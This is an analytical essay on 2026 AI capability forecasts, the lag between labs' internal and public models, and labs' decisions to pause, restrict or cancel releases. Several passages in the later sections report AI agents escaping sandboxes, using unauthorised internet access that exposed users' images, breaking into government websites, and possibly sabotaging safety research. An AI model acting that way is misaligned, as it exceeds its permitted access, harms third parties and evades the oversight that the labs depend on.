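Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k is the steepness. METR originally gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which implies a k of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would succeed on roughly a quarter of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works.

METR's first analysis, in March 2025, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published that January with 228 tasks instead of 170, gave the same long-run rate but faster rates for recent years. These rates can be tested on a later model. Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours, and extending each trend from there to the arrival of GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 gives:

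| Trend METR fitted in January 2026 | Doubling time | Growth per year | Implied horizon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 14 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 24 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 49 hours |

In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. If a working week means 40 hours, the forecast from the long-run trend was too low by a factor of almost three, and the one from the most recent trend was too high by about 20%. The exponential shape held up well, but a forecaster also had to pick the right stretch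 of history to fit, because forecasts from the three choices differ by more than a factor of three after only nine months.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance each of less than about 15 hours and more than about 40. By early March, METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). GPT-6 Astra then reached about 1.7 times the median, near the top of the range, with almost four months left in the year.

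*METR Time Horizons*, another forecast from early 2026, applied the argument about RL budgets. It estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of compute. By METR's November figures, horizons were still growing tenfold a year, even though at least one lab's RL budget seems to have reached the limit in 2025. Better base models and AI help with research may have compensated. The slowdown may still come in 2027.

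The estimates for single models are much less certain than the trend. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, and the rest were estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case, but a systematic error of plausible size could shift each horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way.

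*WeirdML Time Horizons* reports a similar trend on a separate set of machine-learning tasks, with time horizons doubling every 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8) between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. However, its estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon is 38 hours, about three times METR's figure.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nine months later, had one of about an hour. Some of the fast growth since 2024 could come from models crossing this easy stretch, which would make the 89-day doubling time a poor rate to extrapolate. This can't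 explain the 2026 results, because every leading model was well past 30 minutes by then.

METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most work lacks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. The extrapolated horizon for September 2026, at an 80% success rate, was 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam derived the 26.7 hours from capability index scores, so the conversion may account for some of the gap. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam answers at length. But METR agrees that models do worse on messier work, and Faisal reports that in METR's November tests no model met the standard on tasks that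 required judgment. The horizon trend is good evidence about self-contained technical tasks, but much weaker evidence about when a model could take over a researcher's job.

### GPT-5 and forecasts that were too high

Some forecasters expected too much progress in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments that labs would scale up RL enough for 50% horizons to reach eight hours by August 2025, though Greenblatt had not presented this as the most likely outcome. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the eight-hour figure was 3.5 times too high. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose to about 3.6 hours, which makes the figure 2.2 times too high. Progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but there was no very large jump despite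 much more RL.

The name GPT-5 also encouraged people to expect a larger jump than they got. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP in total, only about three times its estimate for GPT-4, whereas earlier steps in the series had been about a hundredfold. On Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-5 scored 24 points above the original GPT-4 but only 3 above o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Most of the progress people might have expected from GPT-5 had already reached them through o1 and o3.

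*AI 2027*, a scenario that members of the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also overestimated early progress. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) checked it that August. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from about 64% to 85% by the end of the month. The actual score was 75%, so the gain was about half what was predicted. The faster of the scenario's two curves also predicted 80% horizons of four hours by the end of 2025. The longest that METR had published by then was 32 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the prediction was more than seven times too high.

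These misses came from expecting a new source of progress to take effect faster than it did. The long-run METR trend would have been a more accurate forecast for 2025 than the faster curve in *AI 2027*, but that trend was much too slow for 2026.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the limits of a smooth trend

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small interactive environments without stating the rules or the goal, so it has to explore and plan. When ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, launched it in March 2026, every frontier model scored under 1%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September using the standard harness (the program that connects a model to the test), which lets a model keep notes as it goes. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up.

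Nobody could have predicted when this jump would happen from the March scores, which were all close to zero. Under the formula behind Epoch AI's index, going from 1% to 62.7% would take a gain of about 24 index points if ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI. That is as much as the whole improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and it took less than six months. Either ARC-AGI-3 has a much steeper slope, so that scores rise quickly once models get close to the ability it requires, or models improved at this kind of task far more than they did on average. A forecaster in March could not have known the slope, because estimating it requires models that score well above zero and well below 100%.

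Scores also depended on the harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, 37 points more than with the standard one. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, attributes GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% to a special set-up. That 37-point gap is several times larger than the 7.6-point gap between the two models on the standard harness. A forecast that a model would reach 90% by December 2026 would have been right or wrong depending on which harness it specified.

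Jumps also occur in measurements that seemed to follow a trend. *Think Fast*, a study using data from 2019 to April 2026, estimated time horizons for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra at 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The forecast for 2028 came true more than a year early, and the one for 2030 may have come true more than three years early. The test doesn't allow written reasoning, so longer reasoning can't explain the gain. A better base model is a likelier cause, since OpenAI's pretraining loss had begun to fall much faster that February.

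People who trust trends can answer that a single test is the wrong thing to forecast, and that averages are much more predictable. METR relies on this in its safety work. When it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it checked that the model fitted the horizon trend, then extended the trend by six months to estimate the most that OpenAI's models might be able to do. This approach is reasonable, but the result depends on the growth rate used. The model's horizon was 2.9 hours. Six months of growth would raise that to about 6 hours at the 165-day doubling time METR then had for models since 2023, or about 12 hours at the 89-day doubling time it published two months later. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in under three months.

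Even a broad average can start rising faster or slower when training methods change. On Epoch AI's index, the original GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, a gain of about 3 points a year. Extending that line gives a best score of about 133 for April 2025, when o3 scored 146.8. Using the bottom of the uncertainty range for GPT-4's score raises the forecast only to 137. Extending the faster climb from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3 gives a forecast that is too high, 159 for November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures around the arrival of reasoning models, though perhaps not for tasks whose results are hard to check.

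A smooth trend therefore works well over several months if the training recipe stays roughly the same. The extrapolation from o3 missed by 5 points, while the one that spanned the arrival of reasoning models missed by 14. A change in the recipe is a jump, and outsiders have predicted the timing of such changes no better than that of the jump on ARC-AGI-3. For a forecast a year or more ahead, it makes sense to extend both the slow and the fast recent rates and treat the range between them as likely, with some chance of a result outside it. The index can't be used to predict which tests models will master in that time.

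Experienced forecasters still change their dates a great deal in response to new evidence. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would exist before 2029. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called the acceleration "very unexpected" and wrote that they all now expected such an AI in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. By their calculation, AI was already speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* had predicted it would five months later. In August 2025 the same scenario had looked too fast, so a forecaster who had responded by slowing it down would have been further off in 2026.

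## How long models stay inside the lab before release

Forecasters who extend trends from released models are behind the labs, which have newer models they haven't released. This lag is hard to measure because labs publish few of the necessary dates.

### Where the count starts and stops

The length of a model's stay inside the lab depends on whether the count starts at the end of pretraining, on the day staff could first use the model, or at the end of RL. Suppose pretraining ends on 1 January, staff get an early version on 1 March, RL ends on 1 April and the public gets the model on 1 June. The release gap is then five months from the end of pretraining, three from first internal use and two from the end of RL. Staff can get a model before its training is finished. Most of the results in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview come from a later snapshot than the one staff first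 used.

Hardly any model has more than one of these dates on record, so the documented gaps measure different things:

| Model | Counted from | Counted to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Earliest known version, November 2023 | Release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | Training, early 2024 | Release, June 2024 | 2 to 5 months |
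| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | Training, early 2024 | Release, October 2024 | 6 to 9 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First wide internal use, 24 February 2026 | Release to selected partners, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | First wide internal use of Mythos Preview | General release, 9 June 2026 | 105 days |
| Anthropic's unreleased model of August 2026 | August 2026 | Still unreleased on 4 December 2026 | Over 3 months |

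The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2025 that Sonnet's training had taken place 9 to 12 months earlier. Amodei didn't say which of the two versions he meant, or whether "training" meant only pretraining. Both versions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have the same pretraining loss, so Anthropic probably built all three on one base model. If Amodei meant that base model's pretraining, Anthropic was still releasing new models built on it 10 to 13 months later.

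The ten-month figure for o1 starts from the first reports of an internal OpenAI project called Q*. OpenAI had not finished o1 by then, so the figure measures how long it kept a new method private and is weak evidence of how long a finished model waited for release.

Fable 5 is a different and slightly stronger model than Mythos Preview. The 105 days for Fable 5 are therefore how long the public waited for a model about as capable as the one Anthropic's staff already had.

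Some models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic described a strong internal model, Model 2, that it had no plan to release. It told Axios that it routinely trains and tests many exploratory versions it never means to ship (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). An average over released models excludes these models.

### What fills the gap

Labs spend much of the time between the end of pretraining and release on more training. Observers generally think OpenAI spent most of GPT-4's seven-month gap on safety work and on getting the model to follow instructions better. A model for sale also needs training that a research tool does not. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, gives the examples of making animated videos and designing slides, neither of which helps Anthropic's staff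 build the next model. Patel also lists user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud companies, legal work and public communications as work needed for release.

Safety testing partly overlaps with training, and outsiders often can't tell how long it takes. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with an AI model's help, lists how long outside testers had access to each model before launch. It leaves out the many models whose developers disclosed outside testing but not its length.

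A lab may then have to build new safeguards. For Fable 5, Anthropic added classifiers, programs that screen for risky requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and frontier AI development, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. It made them broad and hard to evade "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and put off making them more precise until after the launch. Customers got Fable 5 sooner as a result, but the classifiers also flagged some harmless requests. In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8.

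A shortage of computing power can also delay a release. A lab may be able to run a large, slow model for a few thousand employees but not for millions of customers. One solution is distillation, in which the lab trains a smaller model to imitate the larger one. That takes time, and the public may end up with a weaker model than the one staff use. Capacity was still limited after Fable 5 launched. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026), Anthropic included the model in subscriptions for only the first two weeks. After that, subscribers would have to pay for their usage until Anthropic had enough capacity to include it again.

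### Delays in the EU and UK

Models reach some countries later than others. In *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the research organisation GovAI looked at 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that, relative to the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta's rates were the highest, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

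Of the 68 cases, GovAI attributes 56 (82%) mainly to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially where companies had trained on personal data. Products that handled images, audio or live video seemed to face more trouble than text products. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. GovAI calls its attributions tentative. It worked from public sources, and companies have some reason to blame regulators for delays that would have happened anyway.

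GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any delays. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026. Delays became rarer, and between January and May 2026 the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be the larger barrier for Europeans, since US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable temporarily.

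These delays seldom affected the strongest model available. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The EU waited once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, although European developers could build on the model from the day of its American release. The delays also matter little to forecasters, who can test a model once it is released in any one country.

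### Competition shortens the gap

A lab that holds back a finished model loses money. In June 2026 the policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), pointed out that a lab earns back much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release. After that, rivals catch up and prices fall, so each week of delay shortens the time the lab has to sell the model at a higher price.

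According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, since January 2026. If open developers keep improving at their own pace, a lab that waits two months to release its best model loses about half the time it would have had before a free alternative caught up. The loss may be smaller, because open developers train partly on the output of released models, so a delay would slow them too.

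### How much earlier lab staff know

In spring 2026, Buck and Anders of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to quantify the value of inside information in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* They compared a job at a leading lab, with its usual access to private information, to a crystal ball that shows what an outsider will know n months from now, and asked what value of n would make the two equally useful to someone trying to make AI go well. Buck's answer was 2.5 months, and the lab employees Buck had asked gave a similar median.

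One of the three judgments that made the number small was that labs now release models soon after they finish training and testing them. OpenAI's staff knew how good GPT-4 and o1 were many months before anyone else did, but Buck and Anders doubted that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months. Even for Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't use, test results came out within about six weeks of its first internal use.

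They also thought that few of the labs' secrets about methods mattered for long. OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them, and OpenAI was at first secretive about RL on chains of reasoning, but by 2026 both were public. Open-weight models were not far behind, despite being trained with less compute, and their developers had described much of how they trained them.

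Finally, employees also miss a lot. They know some of their own company's secrets but not other companies'. ChatGPT's reception surprised its builders, and DeepSeek-V3 was better than most people at American labs had expected. Buck and Anders thought the most valuable inside knowledge was about safety work, such as how labs train a model's character, rather than about what new models can do.

The estimate is one person's guess, as Buck says, and it applies to an unusually well-informed outsider who talks to lab staff all the time. For most people the lead would be longer. Buck and Anders also expected the trend to reverse if one company pulled ahead because its own AI was speeding up its research. That company would feel less pressure to release and could keep its best models inside for longer.

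### Evidence from late 2026

Part of that seems to have happened since, as METR's November 2026 assessment suggests that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The same month, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They described the two companies' unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones and said staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Unreleased models had also produced public results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic mathematician obtained with a research version of Claude.

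Patel expects the gap to keep growing because a leading lab's incentives are changing. Preparing a release diverts effort from building the next model, and each stronger model could provoke the public or the government, especially once AI starts replacing office workers. Current sales also look less important to a company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first. Ball's argument about training costs counts against this prediction, and both companies were still releasing new frontier models in late 2026.

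Published figures allow a rough check on the size of the lead. METR's chart of Anthropic's capability index dates each internal model from when most employees could use it. Jacob Brinton used this chart in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* to calculate that the best internal model was ahead of the best public one by an average of about 5 points between late February and late September 2026, or 5.4 allowing for the period when Fable was withdrawn. dprkay puts the recent trend on that chart at 29 points a year, so the lead in points can be converted into time. OpenAI's published losses allow a similar calculation.

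| Comparison | Internal lead | Recent pace | Lead as time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, average, February to September 2026 | 5 index points | 29 a year | 2.1 months |
| Anthropic, best internal model against Fable 5.2, early December 2026 | 6.9 index points | 29 a year | 2.9 months |
| OpenAI, November model against GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.029 in loss | 0.156 a year | 2.2 months |

All three results are between two and three months, close to Buck's guess and well short of the six months some outsiders assume. Anthropic's lead in December was larger than its earlier average, which fits the claim that the gap is widening. But one measurement is weak evidence of a trend, because the gap shrinks with each release and grows with each new internal model. Measured against the September internal model alone, Fable 5.2 cut the gap from 4.4 points to 2.4. The November internal model accounts for the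 rise to 6.9.

An average score can also hide a larger lead in one area. On METR's chart, dprkay found that a model labelled Model 2 was less than 2 points, or about three weeks of progress, above a public model of the same date. This is presumably the Model 2 that Anthropic decided not to release. It did much better than that small lead suggests on Anthropic's test of whether a model could substitute for the company's researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives its score as 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 may be specialised for internal work, or that Anthropic may have considered it too dangerous to release.

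OpenAI's Olympiad model is an earlier case of a specialised lead. Acharya and Delaney noted in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 while planning to hold the Olympiad model back for months. The model had a large lead in mathematics, but OpenAI's staff did not necessarily have a model that was months ahead at everything.

### Why months understate the lead

The same number of months represents a larger lead in ability when progress is faster. Suppose some measure of ability, such as METR's time horizon, doubles every D months, and the public gets each level of ability L months after the lab's staff. The internal model is then ahead by a factor of

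lead = 2^(L/D)

For a given lag, doubling the speed of progress squares the lead. With a lag of three months, the lead is a factor of 1.4 if ability doubles every six months and a factor of 2 if it doubles every three.

The Decoder reports Anthropic's estimate, close to METR's latest, that the length of task AI can reliably handle now doubles about every four months, down from seven. The change affects three of the lags discussed above as follows:

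| Lag | Lead if ability doubles every 7 months | Lead if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 42 days (Mythos Preview) | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 7 months (GPT-4) | 2.0 times | 3.4 times |

At the older pace, a lab that waited seven months before release had an internal model with twice the time horizon of its public one. At the newer pace, it would reach the same lead in four months. Labs could therefore release models much sooner than OpenAI released GPT-4 without narrowing the gap between their public and internal models. The article *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a large gap makes it more likely that AI will advance faster than society can understand and respond to it.

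The index scores show the same effect. The 5-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet took nearly four months, whereas at 29 points a year the same gain takes about two months. OpenAI's 0.029 lead in loss would have taken about 16 months to build up at the rate before February 2026.

How much the lead has grown depends on how much progress has sped up, which is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimates for Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including other labs' models gives 1.4. If ability had been doubling every six months before the speed-up, a three-month lag would now mean that internal models have 1.5 to 2.7 times the ability of public ones. The formula also assumes that internal and public models follow the same trend. That assumption fails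 for a model like Model 2 that is much further ahead at AI research than at most other tasks.

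## Decisions to restrict, delay or cancel a release

Labs also hold models back on purpose. The usual precedent is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse such as automated fake news. OpenAI released a small version in February and the full model in November. In 2026 labs made several such decisions, some before the model in question existed.

A lab can hold a model back before pretraining, before its own staff use it, before selected outsiders get access, or before general release. An early decision covers more risks than a late one. Refusing to sell a finished model keeps criminals from using it for cyberattacks, but it does nothing about a model that breaks out of a test environment during training. Postponing pretraining delays both risks, but because there is no model to test yet, the lab has to rely on forecasts of its abilities that may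 be badly wrong.

| Point of decision | Case | Stated reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | Anthropic's next frontier model, November 2026 | Security of the weights, quality of alignment | Start moved to January 2027 or later |
| During training | OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | Safety and security work | Training and evaluation paused |
| Before wide internal use | Claude Mythos Preview, February 2026 | Worrying signs early in training | 24-hour review, then wide use by staff |
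| Before limited access | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Cyber defence | Selected partners only |
| Before general release | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Worse results than its predecessor in two safety tests | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
| Before general release | Anthropic's new frontier models, announced November 2026 | Misuse classifiers not good enough | Some launches pushed back |

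### Before pretraining and during training

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that labs must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier.

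Amodei followed this on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed legislation and listed what Anthropic was already doing. The company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the main aims were to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights, the parameter values that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards, and the lab can't take the copy back, so there is a good case for fixing security before the weights exist. Amodei wrote that no incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

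Anthropic is continuing its other research during the pretraining delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes a footnote in which Amodei expects smaller-scale work to "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, RL and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months. It will wait longer if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory in January.

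Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In the AI Futures Project's model, however, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks the model slightly understates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The effect is small because research continues while the pretraining run waits, so the run can start in January with better methods.

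These two views are partly about different things. Anthropic loses six weeks of sales when a model reaches customers six weeks late, even if the company is nearly back on its earlier trajectory a year later. At the recent pace of 29 points a year on Anthropic's capability index, a complete six-week halt in research would set the company back about 3.3 points, roughly half of its best internal model's lead over Fable 5.2. The actual loss should be smaller because research did not halt. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much smaller, and the AI Futures figure comes from a very uncertain model of how AI speeds up research.

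A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation and would spend the six weeks on later training that it would have done anyway. Anthropic's published losses make this plausible. The company had new internal models in August, September and November, and a base model usually needs a lot of further training. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly. The staff transfers are also some evidence against a fake pause, since moving more than 100 people off capabilities work would slow that work whatever the training schedule.

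OpenAI paused its training later in the process, with models already running. On the day of Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, a call for agreed limits on AI, in which they disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Constantin quotes them as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost". According to the passage as translated in 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), the pause was for work on safety and security. Altman and Brockman added that OpenAI increasingly has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs hold themselves to the same standard.

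OpenAI's call to slow AI development came after a series of incidents, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). In one, an AI agent doing search tasks during training found a gap in OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and used public chatbot services, which exposed users' images. In others, agents got into government websites without authorisation.

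It is unclear exactly when OpenAI paused training. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Two days later, Dupré (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that the company was slowing both development and releases. These accounts could describe two separate pauses or a single one that lasted into September. OpenAI soon regained lost progress, and by November it had an unreleased model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra's.

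OpenAI reacted to known failures, whereas Anthropic acted on a judgment about a model it had not yet trained. Acting in advance avoids the harm a failure causes, but it makes deciding when to resume harder, because a lab that has seen a failure knows what to fix and can check whether the fix works. Amodei's condition for starting in January is that Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress, and outsiders have no number to compare that with.

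### Before wide use inside the lab

Anthropic's 24-hour alignment review of Claude Mythos Preview was a short delay of this kind, and the company later imposed a longer one. Amodei wrote that it had "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" (quoted in Johnson, 2026), limiting the model's use while staff tested it further and strengthened monitoring and controls. Johnson's article, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, presents the delays to training, internal use and release as one six-week hold on one model. Amodei described them as separate decisions, and the six weeks apply to the pretraining run.

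Limiting internal use addresses risks that exist before any customer has the model. An agent with access to a lab's code and computers could damage them, copy itself elsewhere or secretly sabotage safety research. Johnson notes that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments, and some hacked real systems while pursuing a goal.

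Amodei also announced an experiment aimed at how quickly AI improves AI. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026) quotes the full wording in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Under that wording, Anthropic can still use the model for other work, such as safety research, and can judge which research the restriction covers. The 14 days also begin only after training. Staff had an early version of Mythos Preview before its training ended, so a strict rule would have to cover early versions too.

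Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Two groups have estimated how much such waits would delay later AI milestones if labs kept them up while AI took over a growing share of the research. Lifland estimates the delay in reaching an AI that fully automates AI research and one that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the delay in reaching superintelligence.

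| Waiting period | Automated AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. Suppose the older model makes research 2 times as fast as unaided research, and the new one makes it 2.2 times as fast. During a 14-day wait, the lab does 28 days' worth of unaided research instead of 30.8. It then needs about 1.3 days with the new model to make up the difference. One wait therefore delays research only slightly, but the delay recurs with every new model and grows when each model is a bigger step up from the last, so later milestones slip further than earlier ones.

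The two sets of estimates roughly agree, but they are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Both also assume the lab applies the rule consistently, and Lifland calls it generous to assume that a 60- to 90-day wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

By these figures, the proposals fall short of Amodei's own aim. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock's 126 days is about a third of a year. Häggström thinks the 14-day version is hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude will separate the start of runaway self-improvement from superintelligence, in which case the waits would total at most 84 days. But Lifland calls the effect of 14 days non-negligible and thinks a lab that has kept to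 a short wait will find it easier to keep to a long one. On his figures, the wait would also delay dangerous capabilities by more than postponing the pretraining run, which got most of the headlines.

### Before limited access

Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a lab giving a model to only some outsiders. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which offered the model to selected partners for cyber defence. If defenders get a model that is good at finding software flaws before attackers do, they can use it to find and repair the flaws in their own systems first, although a repair protects people only after they install it.

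The head start lasted 63 days, until the general release of Fable 5, which was at least as capable. Fable 5's classifiers still restricted the most dangerous uses.

Anthropic has since offered its strongest model in two versions. On 9 November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which its announcement describes as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Only those that Anthropic approves can use it, although Rojas lists both versions as publicly available.

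An application process lets Anthropic check who is asking, which classifiers alone can't do. A security team testing its own network and a criminal attacking someone else's may type exactly the same request, and a classifier can't tell them apart from the text. The process still depends on good vetting and on approved users keeping their accounts secure. Restricted access also makes "released" ambiguous in a forecast. Someone who predicted in March 2026 that Anthropic would release a model of Mythos Preview's strength by May would have been right only if access for selected partners counted as a release.

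Labs don't entirely control these decisions. Parekh recounts that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. A customer would have seen a model suddenly become unavailable, whether the lab or the government had made the decision.

### Before general release

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). At the end of September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, told the newspaper that the model fell short of the company's standards.

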